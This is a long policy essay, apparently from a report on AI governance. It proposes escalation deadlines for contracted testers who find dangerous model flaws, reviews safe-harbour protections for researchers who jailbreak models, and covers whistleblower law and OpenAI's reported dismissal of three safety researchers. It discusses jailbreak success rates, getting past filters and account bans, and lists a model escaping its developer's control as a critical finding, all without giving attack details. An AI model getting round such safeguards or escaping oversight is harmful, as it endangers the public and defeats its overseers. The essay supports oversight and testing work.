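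None of the published terms gives a tester who has found an unresolved danger all three things they need. The claim that agreements lack escalation procedures is too broad for disputes, because OpenAI now has a route for those, but it holds for dangers as far as the public terms show. The full contracts could prove it wrong, and a developer that had agreed to better terms could easily show this by publishing the clause.

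If the tester in the invented case worked under Transluce's terms, the tester could write to the board committee the same day the managers decided to keep the release date. The evaluator could not do this under OpenAI's whistleblowing policy. But the committee might not answer before Thursday, and the tester could not publish results about the internal model until its release. The tester could perhaps announce that the developer's restrictions had affected the tester's conclusions. The public would then know that something was missing but not what, and the developer could call the announcement a mischaracterisation.

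## Writing an escalation procedure for outside testers

The contracted tester in the invented case has no designated person to warn, no deadline for the developer's answer, and no clear right to take the warning elsewhere if the developer does nothing. People who find security flaws in other companies' software have had something close to all three for decades.

### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

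In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder of a security flaw tells the product's maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled such reports since 1988. Its manual, *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, describes a finder who keeps working out what to do about the flaw and whom to tell until there is nothing more to do and no one else to inform.

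If the maker does not reply, the finder can give notice and publish, or ask CERT/CC for help. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the centre tries to verify the report, then decides whether to take the case. It turns down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or its staff lack time. If it accepts, it contacts the maker and starts planning a public notice.

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not the maker has a fix. It may publish earlier if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix means changing an established standard. The maker can negotiate over the date but can't prevent publication by staying silent. Unlike a testing group, CERT/CC doesn't need the maker to invite it back.

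European law is making part of this compulsory. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of digital products to have a disclosure policy by December 2027, according to the *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*, a tracker from HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes. The requirement may not apply to a model that customers use only as an online service.

### Where the software model breaks down

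The 45-day period assumes the product is already on sale. In the invented case, the release is ten days away, so the deadline has to depend on how soon the model could hurt someone.

A flaw in a model may also have no patch. A programmer can often find and rewrite faulty lines of code, but a model's dangerous answers come from its training. The developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but either may stop the tester's exact prompts while similar ones still work. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the same input can produce different outputs, so passing a test once proves little. If the tester's attack failed twenty times in a row after a fix, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1% would take about 300 straight failures, and that result would apply only to prompts like the ones tested.

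The tester therefore needs the right to retest the fix on the version that will ship. Transformer reported that Britain's AI Security Institute could not do this properly with GPT-5.5.

Some flaws are "transferable", meaning they affect several developers. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a proposal by 34 authors that covers them. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would receive reports and pass them to every affected developer, hosting service and app maker, to government agencies where relevant, and, after a delay, to the public. It is unconfirmed whether anyone has set up such a centre.

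The proposal is mainly for researchers without contracts. A contracted tester may also be bound by a confidentiality agreement that forbids warning a rival developer whose model probably has the same flaw. The contract should let the tester describe the attack to a coordinator, provided the tester doesn't name the developer or reveal anything about its unreleased model. Each new recipient could leak the attack, so it would be sensible to tell the first developer a few days before the others, unless someone is already using the attack.

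The largest difference from software flaws is that some AI flaws are dangerous to describe. Software users can act on a public notice by installing an update or disconnecting a machine. If an AI flaw lets people get help with a biological weapon, publishing the details helps attackers much more than potential victims, who can do very little with them. Publication still puts pressure on the developer, but a short warning can supply most of that pressure.

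### The procedure in contract order

Existing guidance for outside testing omits most of this procedure. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, lists rigour, expertise, appropriate access and security among the elements of an effective outside assessment, but no procedure for handling a finding that the developer rejects. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a government network, has a guide for outside evaluators, *Best Practice*, but it does not cover red-teaming.

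The deadlines below are a proposal. They run from the moment the tester sends the report, and they include weekends.

| | Critical | Serious | Limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The model could help cause mass casualties or a major cyberattack, or could escape its developer's control, and the danger could reach people outside the test within 14 days | The same harms, but more than 14 days away; or serious harm to individual users | A weakness that other safeguards, already tested, contain |
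| Acknowledgement | 4 hours | 1 day | 3 days |
| Developer's written decision | 72 hours | 14 days | 30 days |
| Answer from the board committee, if the finding is unresolved | 120 hours | 21 days | Quarterly summary only |
| Notice to a public authority, if still unresolved | 120 hours | 21 days | None required |
| Short public warning, if still unresolved | 192 hours | 30 days | None |
| Full report, without hazardous details | 45 days | 45 days | 45 days |

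**Severity.** The level depends on how bad the harm could be and how soon it could happen. The criteria omit the success rate because an attacker can usually try again. At the tester's rate of six in twenty, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. Even at a rate of 1%, a hundred attempts would give a 63% chance. A low rate is more reassuring if the developer can show that it bans people after a few attempts.

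The tester chooses the initial level and needs only a reasonable belief that it is right. The report can follow the standard form Longpre and Appel propose, with fields for the system, the time, the flaw, how to reproduce it, the policy it violates and how often the bad output appears. The tester would write "six of twenty attempts, launch filters absent" and put the prompts in a sealed annex.

The contract should name a contact and a deputy, with their telephone numbers, and the tester should send every report to both so that one person's holiday doesn't delay it. At least one of them should have no role in the launch. A general email address is a poor substitute, partly because the tester can't follow what happens to the report.

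**Decision.** A named executive must decide in writing whether to fix the flaw, restrict the model, delay the release or go ahead unchanged, and must give reasons. A reply that the company is still looking into it would not count as a decision. The tester receives the evidence behind the decision, including any test of the filters.

If the executive misses the deadline, or the tester considers the decision inadequate, the original report goes to a board committee. The developer may not release the model while a critical finding is waiting for the executive's decision or the committee's answer. If the committee doesn't answer, the hold stays in place.

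Escalation should be automatic because testers may otherwise be too deferential to the developer. METR acknowledges that in its Frontier Risk Report it set "a relatively high bar" for contesting companies' redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Those decisions may have been sensible, but a tester who fears losing access could make similar ones about a real danger. If the contract requires every unresolved critical finding to go to the board, the tester does not have to decide whether escalating it is worth annoying the developer.

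*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving full, unredacted audit reports to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. That would help the tester only if the report were finished before the model's release, so an urgent finding needs to reach the board separately.

The contract should name a public authority in advance, such as California's attorney general or the EU AI Office. The deadline is the latest time for giving notice, and the tester may go to an authority earlier. A clause that made testers wait would resemble OpenAI's old requirement to get the company's consent. For reports of securities violations, it could also violate SEC Rule 21F-17.

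**Publication.** The short warning gives the model's name, the general kind of danger, the dates of the reports and the developer's response. The developer gets 24 hours to correct factual errors but can't veto the warning. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar chance to correct errors in audits. This procedure would differ greatly from some current practice. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

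### Terms that make the procedure usable

A testing group could have all these rights and never use them for fear of losing its work. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, describes how a developer might punish a company that builds products on its model and complains to the European Commission. It could give the company worse access, charge it more or cut it off. A developer could punish a tester in much the same way, and could also simply not invite the tester back. An invented clause to deal with this might read:

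> The Developer will not reduce payment, access or future work because the Tester or any of its staff used this procedure. If the Developer ends or declines to renew the Tester's access within twelve months of a report, it will give the Tester and the board committee written reasons.

The developer could still drop a tester for careless work or a security breach, but it would have to explain the decision to the people who had received the warning, which should discourage it from inventing a reason. A contract covering the next two or three models would protect the tester better than one for a single model, because the developer would have fewer chances to drop the tester quietly.

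Payment is easier to protect, because the developer can pay in fixed instalments that do not depend on the findings. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, never accepts funding that depends on its results, and for some assessments it accepts no funding. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund. Testers would then depend less on any one developer for income, though each developer would still control access to its own models. The plan calls for the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to start the fund, but someone else should probably choose which testers receive the money.

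The developer should also indemnify the testing group and its individual staff, which means covering their legal costs and any damages they have to pay if others bring claims over authorised testing or a report the procedure allows. An indemnity doesn't stop the developer from suing them, so the contract needs a separate promise not to sue. Both promises should exclude deliberate misuse, such as selling the prompts, and neither can prevent a criminal prosecution.

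The contract should permit each member of staff, as well as the testing group, to speak to a lawyer or an authority. Otherwise, if the director of a small group that depends on one developer decided to keep quiet, the person who found the danger would have to keep quiet too. Staff should not have to notify the developer or their own director before seeking advice. The permission should also cover reports of danger where no one suspects a violation of law, which the federal trade-secret immunity does not cover. The contract can't give the tester a statutory right against retaliation, but it can stop the developer from treating the report as a breach.

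All these rights must survive the end of the contract. Confidentiality duties normally do, and if the exceptions to them expired first, a tester who realised a month later that a result was dangerous could not tell anyone. Access to the model should still end on time. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists access that persists after the work is over among seven security risks of outside testing. The developer should therefore keep the tested version and its logs until the finding is closed, and give the tester access again for a supervised retest.

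One testing group may struggle to win these terms alone, because the developer can hire a less demanding group. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for favourable auditors. Testers could likewise add an escalation procedure to AEF-1, the shared standard for independent evaluations, and refuse work without one. A developer that wanted credible testing would then have fewer alternatives.

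### A proposed timetable for the tester

Suppose the tester's contract contains this procedure. The six successes involved expert-level help with a biological weapon, and the release is due at 10:00 on Thursday of next week. The tester reports the finding as critical.

| Time | Proposed requirement | What happens in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0, Monday 10:00 | The tester reports to the contact and deputy | The contact is on holiday, but the deputy receives the report |
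| Hour 4, Monday 14:00 | Acknowledgement | The deputy telephones the tester and arranges access to the model with its launch filters |
| Hour 24, Tuesday 10:00 | The developer accepts or disputes the severity level | It accepts the level, and the retest begins |
| Hour 72, Thursday 10:00 | Written decision | Nine of 200 attempts have succeeded with the filters on. The managers decide to release anyway |
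| Hour 120, Saturday 10:00 | Answer from the board committee; notice to the authority if the danger is unresolved | The committee supports the managers. The tester notifies the attorney general |
| Hour 168, the second Monday 10:00 | The tester sends the developer a draft warning for factual correction | The developer corrects the description of one filter. The attorney general's office asks for the test results |
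| Hour 192, the second Tuesday 10:00 | The tester may publish the short warning | The public learns of the dispute two days before the release |
| Hour 240, the second Thursday 10:00 | Planned release | The developer must decide whether to go ahead despite the warning |
| Day 45 | The tester may publish the full report without hazardous details | If the release went ahead, customers have had the model for five weeks |

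At a success rate of 4.5%, or nine in 200 attempts, someone who tried twenty times would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. The managers might argue that 4.5% is low, but the board committee would have the 60% figure when it made its decision and would know that its answer might become public.

The procedure ensures that senior people make the release decision deliberately, with the evidence in front of them, and that outsiders hear about it while the developer can still change its plans. It does not let the tester forbid the release. A private testing group probably shouldn't have that power, since it is unelected and can be wrong.

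The hours are demanding, but large technology companies already keep engineers on call for service failures. Board members may be harder to reach on weekends. The committee could appoint two members to act for it, provided neither of them runs the product.

### A false alarm

If the filters had stopped 300 attempts in a row and the tester had found no easy way to adapt the prompts, the tester could close the finding by Thursday of the first week. The developer would have spent a few days of staff time, and the release would still be on schedule.

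A false alarm just before a launch would be more disruptive. If the tester reported at 10:00 on the day before the release, and the executive and the committee each used all their time, the hold would delay the launch by four days. Developers will probably resist the hold more than any other term, particularly when a rival is about to release a model. A developer can reduce the risk of delay by giving testers the launch version earlier. If it refuses the hold altogether, the contract should at least let the tester publish the short warning as soon as the developer releases the model with a critical finding open.

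The tester should face no penalty for a reasonable mistake. If a testing group repeatedly sent in careless reports, the developer could cite those reports when the contract came up for renewal.

### A developer that disputes the severity

The developer might instead call the finding limited because the model's answers are already available online. If it could lower the level by itself, it would have 27 more days to decide and could release the model in the meantime.

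The tester's level should therefore stand until an independent reviewer decides otherwise. Both sides would agree on a short list of reviewers before testing begins and pay them a fixed fee. In the invented case, the developer would raise the dispute by hour 24, and a biosecurity expert would examine the prompts and answers at the developer's office by hour 48. If no reviewer was available, the critical deadlines would still apply.

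The reviewer can be wrong too, so a lower level should change the deadlines but not remove the tester's right to consult a lawyer or an authority. Agreed examples of each level would prevent some disputes. Hurel and colleagues worked with 39 experts to rate the security risks of different kinds of outside access. A similar exercise could rate testers' findings, although new kinds of dangerous behaviour would keep appearing, and the examples would not cover them.

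### A finding too hazardous to publish

The short warning is meant to be safe, but sometimes even naming the general kind of danger may help attackers work out where to look. The developer has an interest in claiming that it would, so it should not decide alone what the tester withholds.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default. According to a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), it also accepts "selective disclosure", or withholding details such as jailbreak methods and sensitive data on weapons. SecureBio's rule is more specific: it withholds hazardous material that is on an established list of things a model should refuse to provide, or that it identifies as hazardous after consulting people from universities, civil society and governments. It does not let developers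 redact a result to hide poor performance, and it states whether redactions materially affect its conclusions.

The contract could appoint a small panel of this kind before testing starts. Panel members would read the evidence in a secure room at the developer's office, so the prompts would never leave the building. They would have until hour 192 to approve the warning or shorten it. If necessary, they could cut it to one sentence saying that a critical finding on the named model remained unresolved.

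If the panel decided that even this sentence was too dangerous, the tester could no longer threaten to publish, and this would probably happen in one of the most serious cases. Only an authority with the power to stop the release could replace that threat. Uuk supports a provision in the European Commission's draft rules that would let the Commission order urgent measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. Whether the final rules kept that provision is unconfirmed. An American tester could give the sealed evidence to the attorney general, but if the developer had broken no law, the attorney general might only be able to ask it to delay the release.

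## Researchers who test without a contract

Once the developer in the invented case releases its model, anyone can open an account and test it. Suppose a graduate student who doesn't know about the earlier findings tries similar prompts on the released version. With the launch filters on, about 4.5% of attempts succeed. The student can publish without anyone's approval, but accepted the developer's terms of service, which probably forbid this kind of testing.

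### What the student risks

The most likely penalty for these researchers is losing their account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended public-interest researchers. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. It repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who was investigating whether the generator plagiarised existing images. Suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. The paper withholds most of the other cases to protect the researchers' identities, so it is hard to tell how common suspensions were. It also describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

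A suspension can also end a test too early for the result to be reliable. If the developer closes an account after five suspicious requests, the student has about a 21% chance of seeing the attack succeed at least once. The student would need about 65 attempts for a 95% chance. After five refusals and a suspension, the student might wrongly conclude that the filters work.

The developer could also sue for breach of the terms. Longpre and colleagues do not name any AI developer that had sued a safety researcher, but some companies wrote their terms to intimidate. In 2023 Midjourney told users that if they knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

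The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, could make a lawsuit more serious. It prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and a company can sue, usually only if it has lost at least $5,000 in a year. A developer might argue that a researcher who got round its filters exceeded their authorised access.

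*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) weakened that argument. The Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for a forbidden purpose had not exceeded authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. The student is likewise entitled to send prompts to the model. But the court did not decide whether a written policy can put part of a system off limits, and a developer could still argue that its filters are a technical barrier.

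Longpre and colleagues also cite OpenAI's response to a New York Times copyright lawsuit, in which OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. This is fairly weak evidence that developers will sue researchers, since OpenAI was the defendant.

The other law is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which generally forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Researchers worried that a developer could claim that its safeguards were such measures.

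### Why whistleblower law rarely helps

If a developer does not employ or pay a student, closing the student's account is not retaliation under California's SB 53 and would not be under Senator Grassley's bill. The EU's whistleblower directive also does not protect someone who learned of a breach outside work.

The student might have a claim against the university if it dismissed them from a paid research job to please a developer that funds the laboratory. In most states, the student would need to have reported a suspected violation of law. Anyone, including the student, can write to California's attorney general, but the developer could still close the student's account afterward.

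### The 2024 safe-harbour proposal

Because employment law did not fit researchers without a contract, Longpre and colleagues asked the companies for promises. Their March 2024 paper compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an accompanying open letter, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

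Several of the companies already had a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules. But these promises mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account, and did not cover jailbreaks or harmful answers. Meta and Anthropic also kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

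OpenAI extended its promise to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the paper, but the scope remained ambiguous. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks on its models but gave no explicit legal assurance, according to the authors' summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Of the seven companies, the paper found an appeals process for suspended users only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

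According to the paper, its authors and their colleagues thought these gaps were distorting research. Some people chose milder attacks over more dangerous ones, or showed their findings only to close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations and, as the paper acknowledges, leaves out anyone who was too worried to start, so it can't show how much research the terms prevented.

It proposes a legal safe harbour and a technical one. Under the legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue, treats the research as authorised under the anti-hacking law, and waives any conflicting terms of service. If someone else sues, the company makes it known that the researcher acted in good faith. Under the technical safe harbour, the company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise the researcher's account, offers an appeal if it does, and restores accounts that it suspended unfairly.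 The student needs both, because a company can keep its promise not to sue and still end the research by closing the account.

In return, researchers would have to:

- test only the systems that the company has listed as open to testing;
- report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days;
- avoid disrupting the service, destroying data or harming other users;
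- stop if they come across personal data, report it at once and delete their copies.

Neither promise would protect the student from prosecution. Generating certain images is a crime in some places, even to test whether a model will produce them, and a company cannot waive criminal law. The authors asked governments to address this legal risk.

### What developers offer now

Anthropic's promise still does not cover the student's work, because its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), which was current in July 2026, excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks at a separate email address, but this invitation does not commit it to tolerating the testing that found them. It also still reserves "final and sole discretion" over who is acting in good faith.

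Under the policy, researchers must not disclose anything about the security flaws it covers until Anthropic gives written notice. Anthropic also states that it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. A cautious researcher could reasonably read the notice requirement as a veto with no time limit. Researchers may report a similar flaw to other AI companies, and Anthropic promises never to restrict those reports, which is more generous than many testing contracts.

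OpenAI invites good-faith research on its disclosure page but makes no legal promise there. The page refers researchers to the separate rules of its bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws. It is unconfirmed whether those rules still contain the 2024 promise on academic safety research. OpenAI also runs a network of outside red-teamers, but it selects the members and commissions their work, which for some is as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The network's members are closer to contracted testers than to the student.

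### HackerOne's AI safe harbour

HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026 to standardise the legal promise companies make to outside researchers (HackerOne, 2026). Any HackerOne customer can adopt the text, and those that do display a badge on their HackerOne page, so researchers can check before testing.

An adopter agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, and grant limited exemptions from its terms of service. It also agrees to support the researcher if someone else sues over authorised work. The protection covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and tests for unintended outputs, neither of which Anthropic's policy covers.

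HackerOne's guide for customers adds that a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith. The two sides should try to agree and, if they can't, look to common practice in security research. The company also may not withdraw the protection retroactively. These rules address the complaint about sole discretion, but the guide doesn't name anyone to settle disputes, so a researcher could still have to argue the point in court if the company won't agree.

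Companies have to opt in to the AI version, whereas new HackerOne programmes get the older version for ordinary security research by default. Adopting the AI version does not change the list of systems a company has opened to testing. A company could display the badge while leaving its main chatbot off that list, so the student needs to read the list too.

The promise binds only the company that makes it, not prosecutors, and covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. If a bank adopts it for a customer-service chatbot built on a frontier developer's model, the bank has promised not to sue the student, but the developer hasn't and could object to attacks on its model.

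HackerOne's published commitments also deal mainly with legal claims and do not mention account suspensions, which the student is more likely to face than a lawsuit. The exemption from restrictive terms might give a suspended researcher an argument against the suspension.

HackerOne lists Anthropic among its customers, but it is unconfirmed whether Anthropic or any other frontier developer has adopted the AI safe harbour.

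### Prosecutors and the Copyright Office

In May 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must try to avoid harming anyone and use what they learn mainly to improve security.

It is not clear that the student is looking for a security flaw. Prosecutors might draw the same line as Transluce's disclosure policy, which covers universal jailbreaks but not most other bad behaviour. HackerOne asked the department for guidance on AI. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the department's policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The department's policy also leaves companies free to sue, does not bind state prosecutors, and could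 change without a vote in Congress.

Researchers also sought protection under copyright law. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from section 1201, on the advice of the Copyright Office. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one that would let researchers study bias in generative AI, and supporters wanted it to cover other harmful outputs too. The NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that the office must consult, backed the idea. Opponents replied that supporters had not identified any technical protection on AI models that researchers needed to circumvent, according to IBM's *Debate rages over DMCA Section 1201 exemption for generative AI*.

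The Librarian of Congress refused the exemption in October 2024. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reported that Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, had concluded that the researchers' problems "arise from third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), an industry group that supported the researchers, had offered the open letter's 350 signatures as evidence that legal uncertainty was deterring them. But the signatures show worry about the law in general, so they are weak evidence about the effect of section 1201.

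The refusal did help researchers, because the Copyright Office clarified that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. Ordinary prompting therefore probably carries little risk for the student under section 1201, although a court could disagree with the office. Perlmutter's reasoning seems right, because an exemption would not have stopped a developer from closing accounts or suing over its terms.

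The U.S. Copyright Office is considering a new round of exemptions. In October 2026 it grouped the latest requests into ten classes, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. It is unconfirmed whether any of them covers AI testing. The office plans to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair, so the exemption for ordinary security research should continue until October 2030.

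### Whether misusers could claim the same protection

Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can claim to be a researcher. Developers have good reason to worry about this, since a real researcher's prompts and an attacker's may be identical.

Longpre and colleagues answer that protection should depend on what people do, judged afterwards. The student could show that they wrote a test plan before the first prompt, reported quickly to the developer, and kept the dangerous answers private. Someone who used or sold the answers would have no protection. This argument is convincing for lawsuits, because a person planning an attack is unlikely to be deterred by a claim for breach of contract, and a legal safe harbour leaves the criminal law in place.

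The argument is much less convincing for accounts. By the time anyone reviews an attacker's conduct, the model may already have helped them. The attacker could also report one jailbreak, keep a better one and look like a diligent researcher. The rule that stops the student after five attempts is a safeguard because it also stops the attacker.

The paper also proposes registering researchers beforehand. Universities, nonprofits or a public body such as the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American programme that shares computing and data with researchers, would vet them and give them access through traceable keys. Each organisation would be responsible for any misuse of its keys. The University of Michigan set a precedent when it acted as the intermediary for research on Meta's user data.

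Registration has its own drawbacks. A developer could accept only a few friendly organisations, as the paper acknowledges. An organisation that is held responsible for misuse may turn away researchers with the most alarming ideas, and an artist like Southen may not belong to any organisation.

The right choice probably depends on how dangerous the model's answers are. A developer could let anyone test for bias, deception or plagiarism, and offer a quick appeal to an independent reviewer if it suspends someone by mistake. It could require registration for tests involving weapons and cyberattacks, then exempt registered accounts from the automatic ban while leaving the filters on. The student could then make the 65 attempts. There is a real risk that an attacker would pass the vetting and gain extra attempts, but the attacker would not get a less protected model.

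Some people will still find a dangerous flaw by accident before they register. A developer could promise not to sue or suspend anyone who stops there, reports the flaw promptly and keeps the model's answer private. An attacker would gain little from that promise because it would not cover a second attempt.

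## Proving retaliation and repairing it

The evaluator in the invented case has more to lose than the student, who has no job with the developer. Suppose the evaluator reports the six successes to California's attorney general and the developer releases the model anyway. Six weeks later, the developer dismisses the evaluator for keeping test logs on a personal laptop. The evaluator did keep them there, but believes the developer would have overlooked it without the report.

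Under most whistleblower laws, the evaluator would have to establish four things:

1. **A protected disclosure.** The law covers this kind of report, made to this recipient.
2. **Knowledge.** The people who decided on the dismissal knew about the report, or at least suspected who had made it.
3. **Harm.** The employer dismissed, demoted or otherwise punished the person.
4. **A causal link.** The report helped to bring about the punishment.

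Harm is easy to show after a dismissal. The employer's knowledge can be hard to prove when the report was anonymous, because a company that has guessed the reporter's name can deny it. Here the managers already had the same findings under the evaluator's name, so a court would probably accept that they suspected the evaluator.

The hardest part is usually proving that the report caused the firing, since few managers put that reason in writing. Claimants rely on indirect evidence, such as a dismissal soon after the report, good performance reviews before it, or a company that keeps changing its explanation. The best evidence is often how the company treated other people who broke the same rule. If a developer fires an evaluator for keeping logs on a laptop, but ten colleagues who did the same got only a reminder, the developer needs to explain why it treated the evaluator differently. But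 the developer holds the disciplinary records, and the evaluator may have to sue to see them.

### Two tests of causation

Under the ordinary test, a dismissal is retaliation if the person would have kept their job had they not made the report. The US Supreme Court applied this test in 2013 to retaliation claims under the main federal law against job discrimination. The employer has to give a lawful reason for the dismissal, and the employee must then persuade the court that it would not have happened without the report.

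Under aviation law and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the employee must show only that the report was a "contributing factor", meaning that it played some part in the decision. The employer then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing anyway. Courts don't define that standard as a number, but lawyers often put it at a probability of around 75%, compared with just over 50% for an ordinary civil claim.

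Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the report played a part in the evaluator's dismissal, and a 65% chance that the developer would have dismissed the evaluator over the laptop anyway. The evaluator loses under the ordinary test, because there is only a 35% chance that the report made the difference. The evaluator wins under the contributing-factor test, because 60% meets the employee's burden of proof and the employer's burden is higher than 65%.

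The leading case is *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS and had to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that people on the trading side were pressing him to slant it. UBS dismissed him in February 2012, soon after a strong performance review, and said it was cutting costs. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury that he had to prove "retaliatory intent".

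The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. An employee must show that the report contributed to the dismissal, but not that the employer bore a grudge. A manager at an AI company might dismiss a worried evaluator in the sincere belief that the evaluator would be happier elsewhere. If the manager believes this because of a protected report, the dismissal can still be unlawful.

Murray did not get the money. In February 2025, after he had been litigating for more than a decade, the appeals court ordered a new trial because of an error in the jury instructions. The judge had told the jury that a contributing factor is anything that "tended to affect" the decision, but the appeals court required proof that his report actually affected it.

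| Law | What the employee must show about the cause | What the employer must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary American test | The report made the difference | Offer a lawful reason |
| Aviation law and Sarbanes-Oxley | The report contributed | Prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway |
| California's SB 53 and general whistleblower law | The report contributed | The same |
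| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposal) | The report contributed | The same |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Nothing beyond the report and the harm | Prove that it had justified grounds |
| British law, for dismissals | The report was the only or main reason | Normally show its own reason, though staff with short service carry the burden themselves |

British law is the least generous of the whistleblower laws here. An evaluator in London would lose if the report and the laptop both played a part but the laptop mattered more.

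### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

The invented dismissal resembles a real, unresolved dispute. On 1 October 2026 news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Kanchwala (2026), in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, reported the more specific accusation that they had shared material with an outside AI safety organisation.

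A week later the three, whose circumstances differ, replied with *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies.

Korbak was the technical contact for METR in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time.

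Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, but the letter's defence of him concerns a different project. He was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, meaning people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch bad behaviour. He says he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Koch and his co-authors quote him as saying that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

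Wang, who helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, says the reason she was given was that she had opened an executive's email. According to the letter, OpenAI had given her access to the account for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

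The three also deny being the source of a September article in *The Information* about OpenAI's Astra model. They add that rumours were circulating that someone had shared a board-level memo, and that OpenAI never raised the matter with them.

OpenAI responded on 9 October. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its statement that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's statements that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that it does not fire people for doing so, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had disclosed. OpenAI also praised their willingness to challenge ideas. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the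 three, and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

On 22 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on the messaging app Signal to chat with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. In OpenAI's view Signal was not an approved app, but the company said it also had other grounds for dismissing them, according to the summary in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026).

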